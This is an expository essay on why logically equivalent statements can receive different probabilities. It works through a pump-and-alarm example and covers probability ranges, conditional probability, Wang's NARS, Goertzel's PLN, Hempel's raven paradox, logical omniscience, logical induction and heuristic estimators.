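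Whether a range is too wide depends on the decision. For the policy that pays $1,000 if the pump fails in silence, the compatible range is 0 to 0.2, so the expected payout is between $0 and $200. If a customer offers $250 for the policy, the firm can expect to profit whatever the true probability is. At $120, the firm could expect either a profit or a loss, so it has to find out more or make an assumption.

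The range does protect the firm from the outsider who bought the policy from one department and sold it to another, if each department sells only at or above the top of its range and buys only at or below the bottom. Stepwise limits on the second wording put the probability of a silent failure between 0 and 0.6, so the department using that wording would sell the policy for $600 or more. The other would sell it for $200 or more. Neither would pay anything to buy it, so the outsider cannot profit.

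Some of the range's width comes from the method of calculation, and more careful calculation removes it. *Convergent Deduction for Probabilistic Logic* (2013) criticises Nilsson's procedure because it either computes the whole range or gives no information. A program can instead narrow the range gradually, so its answer is still correct if it stops early. Ceberio and colleagues do something similar by solving many small linear programs, each with only a few of the known constraints, and keeping the overlap of their results.

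The remaining width reflects missing information, which an expert may be able to supply. Nguyen, Kreinovich and Kosheleva, in *"And"- and "Or"-Operations for "Double", "Triple", etc. Fuzzy Sets*, propose asking about pairs of statements as well as single ones. In their example, an expert gives 0.1 to "a 50-year-old is old" and 0.8 to "a 60-year-old is old". Multiplying gives a value of 0.02 to "50 is old but 60 is not", which nobody could sensibly believe. If the expert also gives 0.1 to "both are old", that value must be 0.

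Knowing the probability of every pair of statements still doesn't determine the probability that three are true together. For two fair coins, take the statements "the first lands heads", "the second lands heads" and "the coins match". Their individual probabilities allow anything from 0 to 0.5 for all three together, and the probabilities of the pairs narrow this to 0 to 0.25. The true value is 0.25. But if "the coins differ" replaces "the coins match", all the given probabilities stay the same and the true value is 0.

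Someone who needs a single number can choose one from the range. In *An Even More Realistic (Non-Associative) Logic*, Goodman, Kreinovich and colleagues suggest the midpoint, which is the average if every value in the range is equally likely. For the pump, the midpoint of 0.8 to 1 is 0.9, close to the 0.88 that independence gives.

This works only if the engineer finds the whole range first. Taking the midpoint at every step makes the probability of an "and" statement depend on how its parts are grouped, which does not happen even under the product and min/max rules. With probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, combining the first two before the third gives 0.2, while combining the last two first gives 0.1. The two pump wordings also get different probabilities again, with 0.9 for "not (A and not B)" and 0.7 for "B, or (not A and not B)".

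## The view that each statement carries its own evidence

Both sentences about the pump restate "if the pump fails, the alarm sounds". But people who say this usually want to know only how often the alarm sounds on nights when the pump fails. Classical logic also treats the sentence as equivalent to its contrapositive, "if the alarm stays silent, the pump is working", which makes people think of nights when the alarm is silent.

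A conditional probability measures what such speakers want to know. The probability of B given A is the probability of "A and B" divided by that of A, which is 0.08/0.2 = 0.4 if the pump and the alarm are independent. The probability of "not A" given "not B" is then 0.48/0.6 = 0.8, and the material conditional has probability 0.88. All three are calculated correctly from the same four worlds, and all three treat a silent failure, which has probability 0.12, as the exception. They differ because they divide that 0.12 by different totals (0.2, 0.6 and 1).

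| What is calculated | Nights that count | Share that are silent failures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B given A | pump fails (0.2) | 0.12/0.2 = 0.6 | **0.4** |
| not A given not B | alarm silent (0.6) | 0.12/0.6 = 0.2 | **0.8** |
| not A, or B | all (1) | 0.12/1 = 0.12 | **0.88** |

If silent failures were impossible, all three results would be 1. This is why the three are interchangeable in a logic that allows only certainties.

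The material conditional is a poor guide to whether the alarm works. Read as a material conditional, "If the pump fails, the alarm stays silent" has a probability of 0.92. Its apparent opposite, "If the pump fails, the alarm sounds", is also very probable, because the pump seldom fails. Given that the pump fails, the probabilities that the alarm stays silent and that it sounds are 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1.

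The different numbers don't expose the engineer to a guaranteed loss either. Gilio and Sanfilippo (2023), in *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals*, explain de Finetti's idea that a conditional probability is the fair price of a bet that is called off, with the stake returned, if the condition turns out to be false. Suppose the engineer buys a $1 bet on "if the alarm stays silent, the pump is working" for $0.80 and sells one on "if the pump fails, the alarm sounds" for $0.40. She gains 20 cents if the pump works and the alarm stays silent. If the pump fails, she loses 40 cents if the alarm stays silent and 60 cents if it sounds. Both bets are called off if the pump works and the alarm sounds, and her expected gain overall is zero.

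### Why "if" is not an ordinary statement

In 1976 the philosopher David Lewis proved that "if A then B" cannot be an ordinary statement, true in some possible worlds and false in the others, if its probability is always the probability of B given A. Ernest Adams and Robert Stalnaker had explored that account of its probability in the 1960s. Suppose an ordinary statement C had a probability equal to that of B given A under every distribution that allows A. Suppose also that A can be true both with B and without it.

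1. C is true either together with B or together with "not B". So P(C) = P(C given B) × P(B) + P(C given not B) × P(not B).
2. Someone who learns that B is true has a new distribution, in which the probability of B given A is 1. C must have that probability too, so P(C given B) = 1.
3. Someone who learns that B is false has a distribution in which the probability of B given A is 0, so P(C given not B) = 0.
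4. Hence P(C) = P(B), which means that the probability of B given A equals the probability of B.

The alarm would therefore have to sound as often when the pump fails as it does overall. This holds in the original example because the pump and the alarm are independent. It does not hold for an alarm that sounds in 90 per cent of failures but 40 per cent of the time overall.

The philosopher Alan Hájek found a simpler counting argument in 1989. When someone rolls a fair die, every statement about the result has a probability that is a multiple of 1/6. The probability of a one, given a result of five or less, is 1/5, which is not a multiple of 1/6, so no statement about the result has that probability.

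Defenders of the idea can let the meaning of C change with the speaker's probabilities, but more often they stop treating conditionals as sets of worlds. De Finetti proposed that a conditional is neither true nor false when its "if" part is false. On this view, a silent failure makes both the pump conditional and its contrapositive false, but the two are true on different nights. Defining "and" and "or" for such conditionals is difficult. Gilio and Sanfilippo checked four three-valued logics and found that none preserved all the basic properties of ordinary events. Their own definitions preserve them, but allow compound conditionals to take other values between 0 and 1.

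A conditional probability is not the probability of any ordinary statement, so the values 0.4 and 0.8 don't violate the requirement that equivalent statements have the same probability.

### A truth value made of evidence

The computer scientist Pei Wang built the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), a reasoning program in which every statement has its own record of evidence. He designed it for situations where knowledge is incomplete and time is short. In *Experience-Grounded Semantics* (2004), Wang argues that such a program can access the facts only through its experience, so its truth values should measure the evidence it has.

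Two numbers make up each truth value. As Wang (2001), in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, defines them, with w⁺ for the amount of positive evidence and w for the total:

- Frequency is w⁺/w, the share of the evidence that is positive.
- Confidence is w/(w + k), where k is a constant, by default 1.

One black crow gives "crows are black" a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.5. Ten thousand black crows give the same frequency but a confidence of 0.9999. High confidence means that one more crow would hardly change the frequency. It doesn't mean that the frequency is close to a true probability (Wang, *Measurements of Uncertainty*, Temple University course notes).

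NARS needs the second number, confidence, to combine evidence. If one source has seen ten crows, nine of them black, and another has seen four different crows, three of them black, the combined frequency is 12/14 and the confidence is 14/15. Someone who knew only the frequencies, 0.9 and 0.75, could not tell how much weight to give each. Wang (2011), in *Formalization of Evidence*, gives this as the reason not to use a single number. When two values for the same statement rest on overlapping evidence, NARS keeps the one with the higher confidence, because merging them would count some evidence twice.

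### Ravens and shoes

In the 1940s the philosopher Carl Hempel described a puzzle about equivalent generalisations. Under what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* calls the Nicod criterion, a generalisation gains support from its instances. A black raven therefore supports "all ravens are black", and a white shoe supports "all non-black things are non-ravens". The two generalisations are equivalent, so if evidence for one is evidence for the other, the white shoe also supports "all ravens are black".

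*Inference Rules*, a chapter of Wang's book *Rigid Flexibility*, adds that a green shirt would then support both "ravens are black" and "ravens are white". In NARS, a non-raven is no evidence about the colour of ravens. Suppose someone has seen nine black ravens, one white raven and ninety white shoes.

| | Ravens are black | Non-black things are not ravens |
|---|---|---|
| Nine black ravens | positive | irrelevant |
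| One white raven | negative | negative |
| Ninety white shoes | irrelevant | positive |
| **Frequency** | **9/10 = 0.900** | **90/91 ≈ 0.989** |
| **Confidence** | **10/11 ≈ 0.909** | **91/92 ≈ 0.989** |

*Inference Rules* attributes the difference to positive evidence, since the two generalisations have the same negative evidence. In classical logic, the truth of a generalisation depends only on whether it has a counterexample, and the white raven is a counterexample to both. Temple University's *Syntax and Semantics*, another page of the course notes, states that NARS avoids the paradox by giving up the principle that evidence supports equivalent statements equally.

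Hempel kept that principle and accepted that the shoe is evidence. *The Paradox of Confirmation* (2006) quotes his explanation that this seems absurd because people tacitly use information they already have. Someone who knows that an object is a shoe learns nothing about ravens from its colour. But if they know nothing about the object, it might be a white raven, and finding that it isn't one rules out a possible counterexample.

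Most Bayesians, who treat support as a rise in probability, also keep the principle, but they consider how much support the evidence gives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology*, the most popular answer is that a red shirt supports "all ravens are black" so slightly that people mistake the support for none. The entry traces this idea to Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum in 1940.

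Suppose there are 1,000 ravens and a million non-black things that are not ravens. Someone thinks it equally probable that all ravens are black and that 100 of them are white. Picking a raven at random and finding it black raises the probability that all ravens are black from 50 to 52.6 per cent. Picking a non-black thing at random and finding that it is not a raven raises it to only 50.0025 per cent.

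However, people see far more shoes and shirts than ravens. In this example, about 1,050 such non-black things provide as much support as one black raven. Karmon, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in 2026 that the problem is general. Unless Bayesians place severe and unmotivated restrictions on people's initial probabilities, the non-black non-ravens a person expects to see together provide support that is not negligible compared with the support from all the black ravens they expect to see. In Karmon's view, this leaves the paradox as strong as before.

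The Bayesian answer and Wang's answer are about different claims. Hempel's generalisation covers every raven in the universe, and one white raven refutes it however it is worded. Wang reads "ravens are black" as a rule of thumb that can survive exceptions. The probability that the next raven someone meets is black should be roughly 9/10, and raising it to 90/91 because of the shoes would be a mistake.

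Which reading applies depends on what is being bet on. Wang combines frequency and confidence into an "expectation", (w⁺ + k/2)/(w + k), which serves as the price of a bet. The expectation is 0.86 for "ravens are black" and 0.98 for the other wording. These are reasonable prices for bets on the next raven and the next non-black thing, which are different events. But anyone who used them as prices for Hempel's two universal statements would face a sure loss, because those bets pay out in exactly the same circumstances.

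A probabilist can also get both frequencies from a single distribution. For one of the hundred things picked at random, the probability that it is black given that it is a raven is 9/10, and the probability that it is not a raven given that it is not black is 90/91. The material conditional, "it is not a raven, or it is black", has probability 99/100. So the gap between the frequencies has the same source as the gap between 0.4 and 0.8 for the pump, and explaining it does not require separate records of evidence.

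Wang would object to this translation because a conditional probability is based only on instances, while NARS also counts shared properties as evidence, such as features that ravens and black things may have in common. Wang also makes the more radical claim that "each statement is like a probability distribution of its own", so the beliefs in NARS don't have to fit any single distribution over possible worlds.

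### Probabilistic Logic Networks

Ben Goertzel, an artificial intelligence researcher, and several colleagues took much from NARS but kept probability theory as the foundation of their own system, PLN. *Probabilistic Logic Networks*, a 2008 book by Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues, cites Cox's theorem as a reason to regard probability as the right measure of uncertainty. They want PLN to handle billions of premises and to agree with probability theory wherever the calculation is feasible. Where it isn't, they add other rules of thumb.

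A PLN statement has a strength, which is its estimated probability, and a confidence, which measures how certain that estimate is. Unlike NARS, PLN also assigns a probability to each term, such as the chance that a randomly chosen thing is a cat. This probability depends on the context. Goertzel (2024) notes in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* that cats are more probable than hydrogen atoms in everyday life, but not in cosmic physics.

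The term probabilities enter PLN's rule for deduction, which goes from "X are Y" and "Y are Z" to "X are Z". If s(XY) is the strength of "X are Y", and s(Y) is the probability of Y, the standard formula is

s(XZ) = s(XY)·s(YZ) + (1 − s(XY))·(s(Z) − s(Y)·s(YZ)) / (1 − s(Y)).

The first product in the formula covers the Xs that are Y, and the rest covers the Xs that are not. For example, the alarm catches 90 per cent of pump failures and sounds on 40 per cent of all nights. If an engineer gets up on 80 per cent of the nights when it sounds and on 35 per cent of all nights, then she gets up on (0.35 − 0.4 × 0.8)/0.6 = 5 per cent of silent nights. The formula gives the probability that she gets up when the pump fails as 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.725.

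This assumes that once we know whether the alarm sounded, the state of the pump makes no further difference to whether she gets up. If she can also hear the pump grinding, the true probability is probably higher. Goertzel calls the independence assumption crude and offers an alternative formula that treats concepts as circles or spheres in a space of features.

In *Uncertain Linear Logic via Fibring of Probabilistic and Fuzzy Logic* (2020), Goertzel also tries to explain the rival rules for "and" and "or" as two guesses about observations that a reasoner has thrown away. A reasoner who uses the product rules guesses that the observations behind the two parts were independent samples, while one who uses the min/max rules guesses that they overlapped as much as possible.

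Goertzel's example is a population of 100 people. Of the 20 people checked for being American, half were. Of the ten checked for being crazy, three were.

| Guess about the observations | American and crazy | People checked for both | American or crazy | People checked for at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest overlap | 0.3 | 10 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Independence | 0.15 | 2 (expected) | 0.65 | 28 (expected) |

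The account is useful because it ties the choice of rules to the evidence. But a shared sample is not enough to justify the min/max rules. If the same ten people were checked for both traits, and five were American and three crazy, the number with both could be anything from zero to three. To get 0.3, one must also assume that all the crazy people were American. Goertzel mentions this assumption in the example, but overlap between the groups checked does not guarantee it.

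The same paper links the two sets of rules to linear logic, in which using a premise consumes it, as buying a chocolate bar uses up the money. Goertzel applies this to evidence. A reasoner that has used the observations behind one statement to support another should not combine the two as if each had separate support.

### How far the two systems agree

In the 2024 comparison, Goertzel multiplied a conclusion's strength (or frequency, in NARS) by its confidence and called the product its "power". The test cases assumed that PLN's term probabilities were very uncertain. Besides deduction, they covered induction, which infers "birds swim" from "swans are birds" and "swans swim", and abduction, which infers "swans are ducks" from "swans swim" and "ducks swim". Induction and abduction give only tentative conclusions.

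| Inference | PLN: strength × confidence | NARS: frequency × confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 0.42 × 0.72 = 0.302 | 0.477 × 0.634 = 0.302 |
| Induction | 0.42 × 0.72 = 0.302 | 0.6 × 0.502 = 0.301 |
| Abduction | 0.2 × 0.42 = 0.084 | 0.4 × 0.296 = 0.118 |

Goertzel concluded that the systems often reach similar results in different ways. The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. For deduction, Goertzel simplified PLN's formula by dropping everything after the first product, and the simplified formula has exactly the same power as the NARS formula for any inputs. The match for induction depends on setting k to 0.5. With Wang's default of 1, the NARS result falls to 0.201.

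The paper also reports a lower power, 0.232, for PLN's alternative deduction formula, but this is an error. The formula divides by the sum of the two strengths only when that sum is at most 1, and here the sum is 1.3. Applied correctly, the formula also gives 0.302.

Goertzel finds that when the term probabilities are well known, PLN and NARS usually give very different results, especially for induction and abduction. In that case, PLN relies heavily on Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of X given Y into the probability of Y given X. NARS can't use the rule because it has no term probabilities.

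### Compounds of "and", "or" and "not"

Temple University's *Implication and Derivation*, also from Wang's course notes, extends the argument beyond conditionals and generalisations. It claims that classically equivalent statements containing "not" may have different values because they have different amounts of evidence. Wang does treat "if" differently from the other connectives. According to *Inference Rules*, "if P then Q" and "not P, or Q" are not equivalent in NARS, because "if" expresses a relation between two statements that must share evidence.

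Suppose the engineer records both the pump and the alarm for 100 nights, and the results match the probabilities exactly.

| Statement | Nights for | Nights against | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| if A then B | 8 | 12 | 0.4 | 20/21 |
| if not B then not A | 48 | 12 | 0.8 | 60/61 |
| not (A and not B) | 88 | 12 | 0.88 | 100/101 |
| B, or (not A and not B) | 88 | 12 | 0.88 | 100/101 |

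The word "if" limits the evidence to certain nights, just as "ravens are" limits it to ravens in the raven example. A compound of "and", "or" and "not" is true or false on every night, so each night counts equally for two equivalent wordings and their values agree.

The two wordings can get different probabilities when records are incomplete. Suppose the alarm's recorder was off for 50 of the 100 nights. On the other 50, both wordings were true 44 times and false six times. On the nights without an alarm record, the pump worked 40 times and failed ten times. A program that checks each wording part by part can count those 40 nights in favour of "not (A and not B)", because "A and not B" is false whenever the pump works. It can't count them for "B, or (not A and not B)", because the truth of each part depends on the missing record. Leaving out the nights it can't decide, the program gives the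 first wording 84/90 ≈ 0.93 and the second 44/50 = 0.88.

Here the two wordings have different recorded evidence, but the program should also have counted those 40 nights toward the second wording, because when the pump works, either the alarm sounds or neither event happens. The value with more evidence behind it is also the worse estimate. It includes the unrecorded nights when the pump worked and leaves out those when it failed, which makes silent failures look rarer than they are.

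The value 0.688 comes from applying the product rule for "or" to two statements that exclude each other, and neither kind of record produces it. Wang uses the same rule to derive the formulas of NARS, but only for values that are independent. The calculation also conflicts with Goertzel's principle about reusing evidence, because it uses the evidence about the alarm twice, once for "B" and once for "not B".

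If NARS derived both 0.88 and 0.688 from the same evidence, its rule for overlapping evidence would keep the value with the higher confidence. But NARS can apply that rule only if it has identified the two wordings as the same statement.

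## The view that a reasoner may not yet have seen the equivalence

An engineer can show that the two sentences about the pump are equivalent by drawing a truth table with four rows. Until she does this or finds another proof, she may not know they are equivalent. On this view, 0.88 and 0.688 are unfinished estimates by a bounded reasoner, meaning a person or machine with limited time and memory. She should eventually give both wordings the same probability, as probabilists require, but she isn't irrational if her estimates still differ.

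Most people know at once that "1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even" is true, but with a much longer row of ones they have to count, even though they have all the information they need. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which gives this example, distinguishes two reasons why someone might not know what a familiar computer program will output. She may not know the program's input, in which case she has to look. Or she may know the input but not have had time to work through the program, in which case she only has to think. Uncertainty that thinking alone could remove is called logical uncertainty.

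### Logical omniscience

A coherent reasoner must be certain of every logical truth, because a logical truth holds in every possible world and the weights of the worlds add up to 1. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. It also follows if the reasoner gives equivalent statements equal probabilities and is certain of one trivial truth, such as "it will rain or it won't". Every other logical truth, however complicated, is equivalent to that one because it is true in the same worlds, so it must also have probability 1.

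The requirement is even harder to meet in mathematics. If the possible worlds include only those where the axioms of arithmetic hold, all theorems of arithmetic are equivalent to one another. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, a perfectly coherent reasoner has to be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it first to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

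A workable theory that lets people be unsure of theorems also has to limit what they may deduce within a case they have failed to rule out. Bloom and Demski's *Logical Uncertainty* describes a problem that arises without such a limit. A bettor who is unsure about the digit might give "the digit is odd" a probability of 0.5. Either "odd" or "even" contradicts arithmetic, and everything follows from a contradiction, including that the bettor will win $1 billion. The impossible case also has a probability of 0.5, so a bettor who accepts what follows from it should value the bet at $500 million or more.

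### Beliefs that change by thinking alone

The British statistician I. J. Good weakened the requirement of coherence in 1950 so that it could apply to limited reasoners. He later called a probability "dynamic" if it changes because someone thinks, without new evidence about the world. In computer chess, one of his examples, the rules and the position already settle whether White can force a win, but a program's estimate of White's chances changes as it looks further ahead. For Good, equivalent statements must have the same probability once the reasoner has shown that they are equivalent.

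In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking rewrote the probability axioms in terms of what a person knows. She must give probability 1 to what she knows to be true, and she must add the probabilities of two statements when she knows they exclude each other. Hacking did not assume that people know everything that follows from what they know. Someone can know X and "if X then Y", and know how to draw the conclusion, but never have put the two together. This also blocks the $1 billion deduction, since a bettor can treat an odd digit as possible without accepting whatever a contradiction implies.

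Hacking's change weakens the sure-loss argument, because a loss now counts against the engineer only if it occurs in every case she hasn't ruled out. If she hasn't ruled out that the first wording is true and the second false, then as far as she knows, the bookmaker's two bets might win her 80.8 cents. But this defence can fail before she recognises the equivalence. Once she knows that "the alarm sounds" and "the pump works and the alarm stays silent" can't both be true, she has to add 0.4 and 0.48, which gives 0.88.

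In 2004, the logician Haim Gaifman made the coherence requirement depend on the reasoner's resources. He considered a limited set of sentences and required their probabilities to be coherent only as far as proofs within that set can establish.

| | Equivalent statements may differ | They must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Good | until she has shown the equivalence | once she has shown it |
| Hacking | as long as she knows nothing that connects them | once her knowledge and the adding rule connect them |
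| Gaifman | if every proof needs sentences beyond her reach | if a proof lies within her reach |

Gaifman's condition is the strictest in the pump example. An engineer could easily draw the four-row truth table, so under this condition the probabilities 0.688 and 0.88 are incoherent even if she hasn't thought to draw it.

The engineer may also recognise the equivalence only partly. Suppose she has checked two of the four rows and is 90 per cent sure that the wordings have the same truth value tonight. Let u be the probability that only the first is true and v the probability that only the second is. If her beliefs about these cases are otherwise coherent, the probabilities of the wordings differ by u − v, which cannot be more than u + v, or 0.1. She can have a gap of 0.192 only if she is at most 80.8 per cent sure that the wordings agree.

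None of these proposals specifies which probabilities the engineer should start with. Garrabrant and colleagues make this criticism of methods that only relax the requirement until someone finds a proof. If she has noticed nothing about how the second wording relates to its parts, Hacking's rules allow her to give it 0.688, but they also allow 0.5 or 0.95.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues' own proposal, logical induction, puts a condition on how a reasoner's probabilities develop over time. They describe it as a market:

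1. A slow process of deduction adds newly proved theorems to a list each day.
2. The reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of $0.75 expresses a probability of 0.75.
3. Traders are programs that read the prices so far, including today's, and place orders to buy or sell at today's prices. The computing time a trader may use on day n can grow like n² or n³, or any other fixed power of n, but not like 2ⁿ.
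4. A trader's holdings have a value in each world. The worlds that count on day n are those that obey the truth tables for the connectives and agree with every theorem listed so far.
5. A trader exploits the market if its holdings never fall below some fixed loss in any world that counts, but their value in such worlds rises without limit over time.

The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader of this kind exploits the market. Suppose that "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day. A trader that buys one share a day risks only what it spends before the theorem appears on the list. After that it gains 50 cents a day forever, so a logical inductor can't keep that price.

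The criterion is a weaker version of the sure-loss argument that considers only bookmakers who can work out their bets quickly and who change their orders gradually as prices change. If they could change their orders abruptly, no price would be safe for a sentence like "this sentence costs less than 50 cents". Bookmakers would buy it at any price below 50 cents, because it would be true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, because it would be false.

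Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Each day, their algorithm adds one more trader from a list of all possible traders. It limits the traders' budgets and combines them into a single trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. Then it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most half a dollar on the first day, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third and so on, whatever turns out to be true. The combined trader can therefore never gain more than $1 in total. This means no individual trader can gain without limit, because the combined trader would then do so too.

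### What the criterion requires of equivalent statements

Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a trader that compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation. It buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, in amounts equal to the price difference. The same strategy works for the two pump wordings. At prices of $0.88 and $0.688, the trader sells 0.192 of a share in the first and buys 0.192 of a share in the second. The shares have the same value in every world, so the trader always gains 0.192 × $0.192, or about 3.7 cents.

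If dₙ is the gap between the two prices on day n, this trader's total gain is d₁² + d₂² + d₃² and so on. The trader never risks anything, so in a logical inductor this sum must stay below some finite limit. The gap therefore shrinks towards zero, and it is 0.192 or more on only finitely many days.

Here the trader profits from the first day, because truth tables are enough to prove the two wordings equivalent. An equivalence that depends on a long proof is harder to exploit. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. Someone can still prove it for any given input by running the program, which takes one day for the first input, ten for the second, a hundred for the third and so on. For each input, "the output is 0" and "the output is neither 1 nor 2" are then provably equivalent, but the proof for the twentieth input takes 10¹⁹ days.

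According to a theorem in *Logical Induction*, the prices of the nth pair on day n must still get arbitrarily close as n grows. The reason is that the following strategy would otherwise succeed:

1. Wait for a day n on which the prices of the nth pair differ by more than, say, 5 cents.
2. Buy the cheaper sentence and sell the dearer. Until the proof appears, some worlds that count may still separate the two, so the trader could lose up to 95 cents.
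3. Wait until the proof is on the list. The shares then cancel out in every remaining world, and the trader keeps its 5 cents.
4. Start again with a later pair.

If gaps of more than 5 cents kept appearing, this trader would gain without limit while always risking less than $1. So from some day on, no gap exceeds 5 cents, and the same argument works for any smaller amount. The theorem applies only to lists of pairs that a program can generate quickly, because a trader that can't write down the nth pair by day n can't bet on it.

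A logical inductor can assign the same probability to two equivalent statements long before that probability is accurate. For example, if a program can output only 0, 1 or 2, the inductor may give the same probability to "the output is 0" and "the output is neither 1 nor 2", even when it cannot yet predict whether the output for a given input is 0.

### How long agreement may take

We can't learn anything useful about a particular day from these results. "From some day on" could mean next week or a billion years from now. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. In their example, every price drops to zero on the 23rd day. By the same theorem, a logical inductor could price the two pump wordings at $0.88 and $0.688 every day for a million years.

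The algorithm they construct does limit how much each trader can gain, but the limit is very high. Their proof implies that the trader in twentieth place on the list can gain at most about $6.3 million, and the limit doubles with each later place. If the trader that compares the two pump wordings were in twentieth place, it would need about 170 million days to reach the limit at 3.7 cents a day. The prices could converge much sooner, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

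Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". For an engineer who needs a probability now, its value is mainly conceptual. It shows that a reasoner can meet a precise standard of rationality that, unlike full coherence, allows it to be unaware of infinitely many equivalences at any given time.

### Independent until shown otherwise

Mathematicians often make good estimates without a proof or a long record of similar cases. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) try to describe how in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Their main example is twin primes, pairs of prime numbers such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true with probability about 1/(ln N)², which suggests about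 N/(ln N)² pairs of twin primes up to N and infinitely many in total. A reasoner can assume independence by default, without knowing that it holds, and drop the assumption if an argument overturns it.

Some arguments only adjust the estimate. For instance, if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30 per cent. Other arguments refute such an estimate entirely. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, until someone notices that one number in each pair is even, which leaves 2 and 3 as the only pair.

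Christiano and colleagues use the term "heuristic estimator" for a program that would reason like this. A proof checker receives a statement and a supposed proof, and accepts or rejects the proof. A heuristic estimator would receive a statement and a set of arguments, which need not be proofs, and always return a best guess. In a footnote, they mention a "very bad" estimator that, like the product rules, multiplies the probabilities of the parts of every "and" statement and considers no arguments.

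A small logical circuit with three random inputs illustrates the resulting errors. Its output is 1 when exactly one of two "and" gates is 1. Treating everything as independent gives each gate a probability of 3/8 and the output a probability of 30/64, or about 0.47. But the gates share an input, so they usually have the same value, and the true probability is only 0.25.

The pump example has the same fault. The product rules subtract 0.192 on the assumption that B and "not A and not B" are independent. Once the engineer notices that they can't both be true, she drops the subtraction and gets 0.88. She still treats the pump and the alarm as independent because she doesn't yet have an argument that connects them.

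If she later learns that the alarm catches 90 per cent of failures, she revises again. The table shows what she would estimate after considering either argument or both.

| Arguments considered | not (A and not B) | B, or (not A and not B) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.688 | 0.192 |
| B and "not A and not B" exclude each other | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| The alarm catches 90 per cent of failures | 0.98 | 0.748 | 0.232 |
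| Both | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |

In the third row, she has learned something true and relevant, and both estimates have moved towards the correct value of 0.98, but the gap between them has grown. The gap between a reasoner's estimates for two wordings is therefore a poor measure of how far those estimates are from the correct value.

Presuming independence also avoids a problem with using the midpoint of a range as the default estimate, as Goodman, Kreinovich and colleagues suggested. Suppose A and B are difficult mathematical statements that nobody can prove anything about. Each of the four combinations, from "A and B" to "not A and not B", has a range of 0 to 1, so its midpoint is 1/2. The four estimates add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one of the combinations is true. If A and B each start at 1/2, presuming independence gives each combination 1/4.

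### Conditions for a good estimator

Christiano and colleagues list six conditions that a heuristic estimator should meet:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its estimate by the same constant (linearity).
- A proof that a quantity is not negative can serve as an argument that keeps its estimate from being negative, whatever other arguments the estimator receives (respect for proofs).
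- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or rearranging the arguments makes no difference.
- If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of X times Y is the product of their estimates.

Linearity and respect for proofs determine when equivalent statements must get the same estimate. Let X and Y be the truth values, 1 or 0, of two equivalent statements. A proof of the equivalence shows that neither X − Y nor Y − X is negative. Because the estimator respects proofs, it can't give either difference a negative estimate once it has that proof as an argument. By linearity, one of these estimates is minus the other, so both must be 0. X and Y therefore get the same estimate, and no later argument can make their estimates differ. Without the proof, the two conditions allow the estimates of X and Y to differ.

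In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all six conditions. Their best attempt follows advice about which correlations in a circuit to track, but it often gives "probabilities" below 0 or above 1. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), presents an algorithm for circuits that satisfies versions of two of the six conditions, linearity and respect for proofs.

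*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) points out that the original conditions are weak. An estimator must estimate 2 as 2, but without an argument it need not estimate 2 × 2 as 4. The paper proposes a further principle, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

One example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information about the digits, each has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. Once all twenty digits are known, the sum is 78. Before learning the first digit, the estimator should have no reason to expect the proof to raise the estimate rather than lower it, because any such reason should already have changed the estimate.

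The product rules do badly by this standard. The gap between the two pump wordings is b(1 − a)(1 − b), which is never negative, so noticing that B and "not A and not B" exclude each other can only raise the estimate for the second wording. Someone who has noticed this once can predict the direction of the error for every sentence of the same form. Estimating 0.688 the first time may be excusable, but using the same rule for the next pump is much less so.

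Christiano and colleagues express the principle in two formal conditions. *Iterated estimation* requires the estimator's present estimate to equal its guess about what it would estimate after receiving more arguments. *Error orthogonality* requires that its other estimates not help to predict its error. Both conditions involve estimates of the estimator's own output. This creates a loophole, because a program could detect such questions and return whatever answer the condition requires.

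They therefore also studied an external test of whether an estimator's errors average out to zero over a known collection of problems. Passing this test can be very hard. They proved that it is #P-hard to compute a certain kind of accurate estimator for products of random quantities that follow a joint normal distribution. This means the task is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical puzzle, for which nobody knows a fast general method. Approximate accuracy is feasible in some cases.

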